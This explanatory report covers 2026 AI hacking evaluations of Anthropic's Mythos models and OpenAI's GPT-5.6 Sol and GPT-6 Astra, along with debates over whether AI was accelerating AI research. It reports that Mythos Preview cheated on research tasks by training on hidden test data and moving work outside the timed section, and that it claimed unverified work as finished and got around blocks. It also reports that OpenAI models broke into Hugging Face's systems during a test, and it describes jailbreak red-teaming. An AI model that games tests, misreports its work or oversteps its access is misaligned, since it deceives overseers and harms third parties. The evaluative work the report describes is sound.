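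Epoch AI's index treats 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% (157 successes) to 27%, though any ceiling of 50% or more gives similar results. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and an Anthropic test in which models steal simulated money from flawed blockchain contracts. Anthropic ran its own models on three of those four, so the index is not fully independent of Anthropic, whose claims it is meant to check.

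Epoch AI gives two main reasons for the disagreement. First, the sceptics often had results only for the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that completed Cooling Tower was the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI plots the two as separate models. Second, several of the tests available at first were nearly saturated. Mythos Preview caused some kind of crash in 97% of CyberGym tasks, so most of its failures came from triggering the wrong flaw. Epoch AI also judges that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw.

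CyberGym also does not require a working exploit, so a model could get far better at building exploits with almost no change in its score. The Microsoft test is no better, because it measures how well a model writes rules for detecting attacks. The essay was a fair reading of the numbers public at the time, but its two clearest on-trend results came from these tests, which could not detect the jump Anthropic was most worried about. Its analysis did not include ExploitBench or ExploitGym, which could have detected that jump.

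Some of the sceptics' points still hold. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of trend, so part of the apparent jump reflects progress across the industry rather than in one model. GPT-5.5 is also cheaper, which matters to anyone paying for attacks. The essay also objects that the comparison dates Mythos Preview from a limited release and other models from general availability. Dating it two months later would reduce Epoch AI's estimate of its lead from seven months to five.

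The evidence supports a jump of several months in exploit development, but not a precise figure or a large lead over GPT-5.5 on every kind of target.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Anthropic also claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities. On the day of the announcement, Carlini and colleagues said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. More than 99% were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not check them. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had.

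Public records also show a surge in serious vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's count across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

But spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time, and the number found depends on how often someone looks. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The OpenBSD flaw was found in a set of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. A thousand runs of an older model might have found some of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a whole codebase.

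Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points avoids part of this problem because every model had one run at each. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6, so it was better at finding flaws given the same number of runs, though its runs may have cost more. The difference was far larger for exploits. In June, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.8, a newer public model. On a later version of the same test, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of targets and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. On the Firefox test, Mythos Preview built full exploits in 70.8% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

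The best-known sceptic on this point is Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a file-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code for the project and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", but allowed that the model might do much better on other code.

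Later discoveries make it doubtful that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found in curl, which is how Epoch AI interprets the result. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for 22 more in the October release, one of them significant. In November another Anthropic scanning service, which may use a different model, sent curl 45 reports, and the team confirmed five. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Some may be in code written after May, but many were probably already there when Mythos Preview scanned curl. Both the small number of finds from one scan and the thousands from a very large search are weak evidence about what a model can do.

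The clearest practical gain was in telling real flaws from false ones. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, noticed few false alarms, and Stenberg saw barely any among the about twenty ordinary bugs in his report. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill with exploits, since building one proves that a suspected flaw is real. Fewer false alarms save maintainers a great deal of checking, even if the number of flaws found per dollar hardly changed.

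### A restricted release outside the safety policy

Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally by February 24, the same month it released Opus 4.6. In April it offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available.

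The card attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking ability. Cheng and colleagues write that their main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into usable building blocks and then join them into complete attacks. Restricting access would give defenders time to repair their software first. In May they expected models of this strength to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

According to a footnote in the card, none of this came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework under which the company had applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. Under that policy, the card assesses chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. It covers hacking in a separate chapter.

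The largest jump in dangerous ability that Anthropic had reported led to its most restrictive release. The company restricted the model on its own judgement, not because the model had crossed a threshold in its policy, so outsiders could not have used the policy to predict the decision or work out when the restriction would end. Another document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, does have two tiers for hacking ability. The higher tier is for models that can run whole operations on their own, invent new attack methods and adapt to stay inside a system. In June, Anthropic placed a model stronger than Mythos Preview in the lower tier.

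### Mythos 5, a small step

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, two months after Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) calls it only modestly better at hacking than its predecessor.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Open-source projects, any crash | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Open-source projects, full control | 12 targets | 13 targets |
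| ExploitBench, share of abilities shown | 69% | 78% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 70.8% | 88.4% |

The Firefox gain is only about 1.1 logits on the logistic scale, although it looks large. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was about 5.5 logits, even with Opus 4.6's success rate rounded up to 1%. Both steps took two months. The comparison probably exaggerates the step to Mythos Preview, because so many of that model's successes relied on the same two bugs.

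AISI found Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview about equal. Mythos 5 finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, the same as the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, but did not finish Cooling Tower. Neither model finished a new range with basic protections such as antivirus software, though Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. AISI again had only early checkpoints of the new model, so these results may understate the capabilities of the version that Anthropic's partners received.

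Alongside Mythos 5, Anthropic began selling the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5. Filters pass requests that look like hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the public got little of the new hacking ability unless someone could get around the filters. Anthropic has since found that its public models can also build exploits when it switches their safeguards off, though fewer than Mythos Preview can. The next update, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests.

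## Claude Mythos Preview on general capability and AI research

Claude Mythos Preview also improved in areas other than hacking. Anthropic called the model a larger jump than most of its earlier releases, and had to decide whether AI was starting to speed up AI development. If it was, later models could arrive sooner and make even larger jumps.

### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones. To look for a change of pace, Anthropic plots the scores of its own record-setting models against time and picks one model as a breakpoint. It fits a straight line to the scores on each side of the break, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

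In a hypothetical example, a developer sets a new record every four months, with scores of 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, a rate of 15 points a year. Two months after the last of these, a new model scores 130. If the break is at the model that scored 120, the later line joins only two points and rises 10 points in two months, or 60 points a year, which is 4 times the earlier rate. If the break is one model earlier, at 115, the later line has to fit three points, so its slope is about 28 points a year and the ratio falls to 1.9. The new model accounts for the whole acceleration in both cases, but the size of the measured acceleration depends on the choice of breakpoint.

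Anthropic's real figures show much the same pattern. The company tried three breakpoints, and the ratio of growth after the break to growth before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, and the line after the break again depends on two models.

The index also has too few hard tests. Most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so they provide little information about how far the model exceeds them, and its score has wide error bars. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different but equally reasonable set could make the model look stronger or weaker. When the company changed the data and the method to test the result, the upward bend remained but its size varied a lot.

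### Eight months of progress in two

One outside estimate equates the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with 8.6 months of ordinary progress. This assumes that the steepest of these slopes, 4.28 times the old pace, is accurate.

Other readings of the same data give somewhat smaller estimates. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain that would have taken about six months at the old rate. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, which makes it about five months early. All of these estimates are imprecise, but they all imply an unusually large step.

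Mythos Preview's size may explain most of its jump in capability. *Claude Mythos #3*, an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the model is larger than any Opus, so it should benefit from both its size and the passage of time. In that view, the model is about as capable as expected, and Anthropic has found a way to make a bigger model worth training. The essay still counts this as a break in the trend because developers can now use size to make progress again.

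Claude Opus 4.7's score supports this explanation. Anthropic announced the model nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. If better methods had lifted all of Anthropic's models equally, Opus 4.7 should have scored further above the line. A jump that comes from size need not recur with the next model, though a developer could produce another by scaling up again.

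The step also looks smaller beside other companies' models. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and concluded that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead, with no acceleration at the frontier as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether the conversion was meaningful, and at least one of Naam's converted scores does not match the public figure. *Claude Mythos #3* accepts the comparison but argues that Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models. Whatever made those models score poorly on Epoch's scale presumably still affects Mythos Preview, so catching up is itself a change. That seems right for judging Anthropic's pace, but Naam's comparison is better for judging how far the best available model had moved.

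### Time horizons beyond the longest tests

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic's index accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. It uses that relationship to predict horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would be one and three-quarter doublings in two months.

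The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly. The prediction for Mythos Preview also extrapolates beyond every model used to fit the line.

*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* explains that METR tested the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, while the index score belongs to the version Anthropic launched in April. Some readers took METR's result to mean that the jump was smaller than predicted, but the two versions differ in hacking ability, and a similar gap in software engineering is plausible.

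METR has too few long tasks to have confirmed a 40-hour horizon, even with the launch version. The wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already included 40 hours. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. According to Anthropic, it generally beat the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability.

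### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model can cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically speeding up progress, to roughly two years' worth in one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of a feedback loop in which each model helps build a stronger one. Hiring more people or buying more chips could also speed up progress without starting such a loop.

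Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks for this assessment. A model that failed them clearly lacked abilities needed to cross the threshold. The table shows results for Mythos Preview and neighbouring models, alongside the score Anthropic treats as equivalent to a given amount of skilled human work.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
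| Speeding up a low-level program | 190× | 399× | 431× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 31× | 61× | 70× | 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 66% | 77% | 85% | 90% = 40 hours |

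Mythos Preview passed every mark except the one for the compiler. Some of its lead over Opus 4.6 may come from elicitation, since Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the first task with an experimental set of tools. Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen in these tests before. It moved work outside the timed part of the program, and it trained its forecasting model on the hidden test data. Anthropic excluded those runs.

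The tasks could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic faced the same problem with biology in 2025 and responded by applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In April 2026, under a policy it had revised in February, it instead concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### Could the model replace researchers?

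Anthropic's main reason was its staff's experience with Mythos Preview. They had used it heavily for weeks, and the executive responsible for the policy judged that it was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement. The judgement is still reasonable evidence about replacement, because a company whose researchers use a model all day would probably notice if the model could do their jobs.

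The staff survey adds little evidence. Of 18 people, one (about 6%) thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold any. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share of staff who thought the model could already do this could have been as high as 27%.

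METR (2026) criticised this kind of evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and was inadequately supported. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how badly people judge such things. It also objected that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could replace the researchers.

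Anthropic supported its judgement with three examples of failure. In the first, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. In the second, a user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident, contradictory explanations before the user asked it to test this, which took a single request. In the third, the model was asked to make a program faster. Over about 160 experiments, it reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded one outlier as a new best.

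These are serious faults in a researcher, and Anthropic had several people working for months on problems like them. But the company picked the examples, with Claude's help, and didn't say how often the faults occurred. Its June report on Mythos 5 did give counts, from 886 ordinary uses of the model. The most common of these faults was stating an unchecked guess as fact, which the model did in 41 uses, or about 5%. In 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it was not, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. A model that makes these errors this often could not run a laboratory unsupervised, but it could still save its users a lot of time.

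An outside partner tested models on an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the same four. Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, though it also had too little time to run many experiments. The problem suited AI unusually well because the model could check its progress quickly.

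### Could it double the pace?

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the bend in its index. The first was that it could trace the gains to specific advances by human researchers, who confirmed in interviews that they had worked without significant help from AI. This is its most direct argument but also the hardest to check, because Anthropic shared the details only with selected reviewers. The interviews may also miss indirect help. A researcher can have the crucial idea alone and still reach it sooner because AI has been writing the code for the experiments.

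Its second reason was that Mythos Preview's score on the index reflects help from older models, while its own contribution would appear only in its successors' scores. That is true, but it's hardly reassuring for a threshold meant to detect the start of a feedback loop. If Anthropic can measure a model's contribution only in the next generation, the measurement will always come too late to inform the decision about that model.

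The third reason concerned productivity. In an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. METR later told Anthropic that it suspected these estimates were too high.

Even a real fourfold gain would not quadruple progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than double, and estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. Suppose that progress grows as a fixed power of productivity:

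progress multiplier = (productivity gain)^ε

If a fortyfold gain doubles progress, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt instead estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That makes ε about 0.4, and a gain of less than sixfold would then be enough to cross the threshold. The fourfold gain from the survey therefore puts Anthropic either far from the threshold or just short of it, depending on the value of ε, which the company did not publish.

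Finally, Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a human's plan, and colleagues had mistaken that for a discovery. But Anthropic investigated only the positive claims, as it acknowledges, so it would not have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

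Together, the arguments make a good case that Mythos Preview could not replace Anthropic's researchers. The case against a doubling of the pace is weaker, because it depends on secret evidence, a loose survey and a disputed formula.

### Whether the steeper slope continued

Later models are better evidence of whether Mythos Preview began a lasting acceleration than any argument about April. They did not move further and further above the old trend, as they should have if the acceleration had lasted. Anthropic recalculates the whole index as it adds data, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

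| Model | Released | Index in June | Index in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (best version) | April 7 | 158.9 | – |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | July | – | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | – | 162.0 |

Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in two months, or about 14 points a year, which is almost exactly the pace before Mythos Preview. At the steepest slope from April, it would have gained nearly 12 points in those two months. Mythos 5.1 gained another 2.5 points in twelve weeks, or about 11 a year.

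Each of these steps is small compared with the noise. The 95% intervals are 7 to 11 points wide, and recalculating the index lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points without any change to the model. But the two steps from April to September add up to only about 5 points, whereas even the lowest of Anthropic's steeper slopes would have meant a gain of nearly 12. The AI research tasks show the same pattern, most clearly in language-model training, where the speedup doubled from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and then rose by only about a seventh.

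By September, Anthropic was calling the jump "a one-time event" that had moved the whole trend line up without making it steeper. The slope-ratio test can't distinguish a one-time shift from a steeper trend when a jump first appears. In the invented example, if the next two models score 135 and 140 at the old four-month intervals and the break stays at 120, the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5.

However, a steady rise in the index doesn't show whether AI is automating research. Anthropic reasoned in April that if overall progress showed no acceleration, AI could not be causing one. That holds only if progress would have kept its pace without AI. If new advances are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the research while the index keeps rising at the same rate. Anthropic came close to saying this in its August risk report, which described the use of recent models as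 a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

Anthropic's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 still put the model below the threshold, but mentioned early signs of possible acceleration. It relied partly on internal measures that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the August report. It also used a new test, CoBench, in which a model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Anthropic therefore again had a test that a model could clearly fail, though outsiders cannot run it.

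METR found that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to train a small language model quickly, which it considered consistent with above-trend gains in some research skills. The model remained below expert level on two tests that require judgement and open-ended reasoning. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence for this assessment, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

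Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the new model moderately more capable than the old one, which suggests another ordinary step rather than a second jump like April's.

Mowshowitz nevertheless rejects Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos Preview remained below the threshold for automated research. Days earlier, METR had published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. He reports METR's estimate as about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3. The central estimate is just under the doubling in Anthropic's policy, and the upper end is well above it.

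That makes his objection strong. An estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to support a confident claim that Anthropic had not crossed the line, though it doesn't prove that it had. The estimate also describes October, before the release of Mythos 5.2. By Anthropic's own reasoning about time lags, any speedup from that model will show up only in later models.

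## From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's first "Critical" cyber rating, 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets formal thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical, whereas Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview outside its safety policy. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI reported that its leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached the High threshold and that testing had ruled out Critical. On September 1, it announced that its next leading model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the first OpenAI model to do so. It released Astra two days later.

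### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes a current limit on how many attacks people can carry out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. With such a model, a criminal group that now needs a skilled person for every break-in could run many at once.

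A model is rated Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The exploit condition requires it to find zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, and turn them into working exploits. It must do this without human help, for flaws of every severity, in many critical systems that are in real use and have been hardened with extra protections. The attack condition requires it to devise a new strategy against a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

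A model could meet the exploit condition by writing excellent browser exploits but fail to find its way around a company's network. Another could break into well-protected networks by combining weak settings and stolen passwords, without finding a new software flaw. Applying the definition takes judgement because it has no associated score and doesn't specify how many counts as "many".

### Why Sol stayed below Critical

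GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got the same rating. The tests behind the rating were becoming too easy to measure further gains. OpenAI's capture-the-flag test used 63 challenges chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved them even with a lot of computation, and Sol solved 96.7% of them.

OpenAI checked for Critical cyber capability using VulnLMP, a test in which a model searches real, widely used software for new flaws and tries to exploit them. The model can follow many leads in parallel for days. A crash counts only as a lead, and to earn more credit the model must produce a reproducible result that passes an independent check.

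Sol found credible memory flaws in hardened programs. In some cases it gained limited control, including through one flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. It never built a complete working exploit, even with some supervision and redirection during the runs. OpenAI attributed this to poor judgement about exploits, saying that Sol searched widely enough but struggled to decide which leads deserved more work and to turn crashes into something it could control.

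Outside testers disagreed about how much Sol improved on GPT-5.5. Irregular found it equal or slightly stronger, with average success on multi-stage attacks up by about three percentage points, to 28%. AISI saw a larger gain on its cyber ranges, where Sol finished The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. On Doing Life, a range with antivirus software on every machine, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished.

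### The August warning

Less than a month after Sol's system card, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for an unreleased model called Astra. It disclosed this the next day, August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing a few days of internal test results in programming and hacking, along with expert assessments.

A year earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology on similar grounds. With GPT-6 Astra, it kept testing until it had a positive finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

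### Sol and Astra on the same tests

OpenAI ran both models on six hacking tests and published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular compared them on three more in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. AISI added a tenth comparison on December 1, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
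|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newer V8 flaws | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in varied software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
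| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Same | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack (Irregular) | Short, well-defined tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | Same | 85% | 100% |
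| Atomic, evasion (Irregular) | Same | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Break into a well-protected company network | No successes | Every completed run |

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort, so the result is a poor measure of its limits. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had learned about old flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw, disclosed in 2024, and used that one to take control of the program. This ability would be useful for attacking outdated software, but it is weak evidence that a model can exploit new flaws.

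OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and the launch table lists Sol at 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol was running into the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Using that higher score is fairer and makes Astra's result a little over three times Sol's, rather than seven times. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits.

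Astra scored 12 points higher than Sol on ExploitGym. If the highest achievable score is still about 65%, as on the original version of the benchmark, Astra reached roughly two-thirds of that maximum and Sol just under half. Astra was also well ahead of its main rival, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 30.4% in OpenAI's comparison, level with Sol.

On the logistic scale, Astra's gain is only about 0.4 logits on SEC-Bench Pro and 0.5 on ExploitGym. It is about 1.6 on the newer V8 flaws (with Sol's corrected score), 1.8 on SRE-Bench with one attempt, and nearly 3 on Sandbox Bench. The larger gains all come from tests whose material neither model is likely to have seen. SRE-Bench uses private programs, and all but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days. Familiar flaws may have raised Sol's scores on the older tests, hiding some of the difference between the models. These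 figures are rough, because Sandbox Bench has only 22 targets and SRE-Bench's 262 tasks come from 19 programs.

Irregular's results are the best evidence that the step from Sol to Astra was larger than the one from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Average success on CyScenarioBench rose by 32 percentage points, compared with about three in the earlier step. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. That comparison uses a later version of the benchmark than the one on which Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in July, so the July result can't be fairly compared with Astra's. The benchmark's difficulty labels are a rough guide at best, since Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones.

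Irregular estimated that each of Astra's successes cost about a third as much as one of Sol's, assuming the same price per token. On SRE-Bench, with four attempts, Astra generated about a quarter as many tokens as Sol.

OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, a test on flawed web applications, because both were saturated. By the time Astra came out, ExploitBench was also saturated, as was SRE-Bench when models got four attempts. Two of Irregular's three Atomic categories are saturated too. The third, Evasion, still has room for improvement, but Astra did no better on it than Sol.

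### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI based the rating on its combined results, but its expert-led tests came closest to the exploit condition. Specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a hardened target, standard research tools and web access. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

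One target was a widely used browser. Astra found several zero-days and, after 29 hours, combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The specialists then noticed that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. If a user opened a single HTML file, the finished exploit let an attacker run commands on the user's computer.

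The other target was the core of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra developed an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI withheld both products' names because the flaws might still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot check how well protected the targets were.

The published results do not meet the literal wording of the exploit condition, because they cover two targets rather than "many" and do not demonstrate exploits "of all severity levels". The rating still seems reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended programs in wide use, and Astra broke one of each in less than two days without expert guidance. Requiring a long list of such exploits before tightening security would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

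OpenAI had retired VulnLMP, the test that ruled out a Critical rating for Sol, by the time it assessed Astra, so it based Astra's rating on a different test. Some of the difference between the two models' results could therefore come from the test setup. The tests that both models took leave little doubt that Astra was much stronger, but they cannot show how close Sol would have come in the expert-led test.

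Irregular's tests showed more limited capabilities. Astra found zero-days in mobile software and in a widely deployed database system, and could run its own code on the database server. It also took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's content sandbox switched off. It did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven Elite challenges. With only seven challenges, a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail them all about 6% of the time. Irregular also tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI gave it web access. Irregular's results are consistent with OpenAI's but don't confirm the Critical rating.

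AISI provided stronger outside evidence about the attack condition. Its Zero Energy test imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and models must find their own way through because AISI planted no route. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got through in all 11 runs that finished and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI described some of the models' work as novel security research, in which they tested their own hypotheses and wrote their own tools.

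An early setup error let the models reach some internal resources that AISI had meant to keep separate, though this gave them no login credentials. The network was also smaller than a typical company's. Nobody was defending it, so the range did not test evasion, the skill in which Irregular found almost no improvement. Zero Energy is good evidence that Astra can devise and finish a new attack on a well-protected network, but weak evidence that it could do so against active defenders.

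### Between the warning and the release

OpenAI already had most of the basic safeguards in August. It had trained Sol to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers could stop an answer while the model was writing it. Automated systems reviewed suspicious conversations, and OpenAI could restrict or ban accounts. The company estimated that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models.

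OpenAI interrupted Astra's development twice, for different reasons. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, although Astra had not taken part in the break-in. The August finding led OpenAI to suspend internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security rules, which included encrypting the model's saved versions, isolating test environments and limiting network access. Some large training runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold for longer, and one restarted on August 28.

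For the release, OpenAI concentrated on refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests disguised to get past a model's training, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because attack programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI also made Astra stricter for accounts it considered risky and added live monitoring that can stop the model if it acts without authorisation.

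Four private companies then tried to get past the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or staging a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and added defences against them.

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of organisations on September 3. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* describes them as enterprise customers with access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Developers and paying ChatGPT subscribers were due to get it within days.

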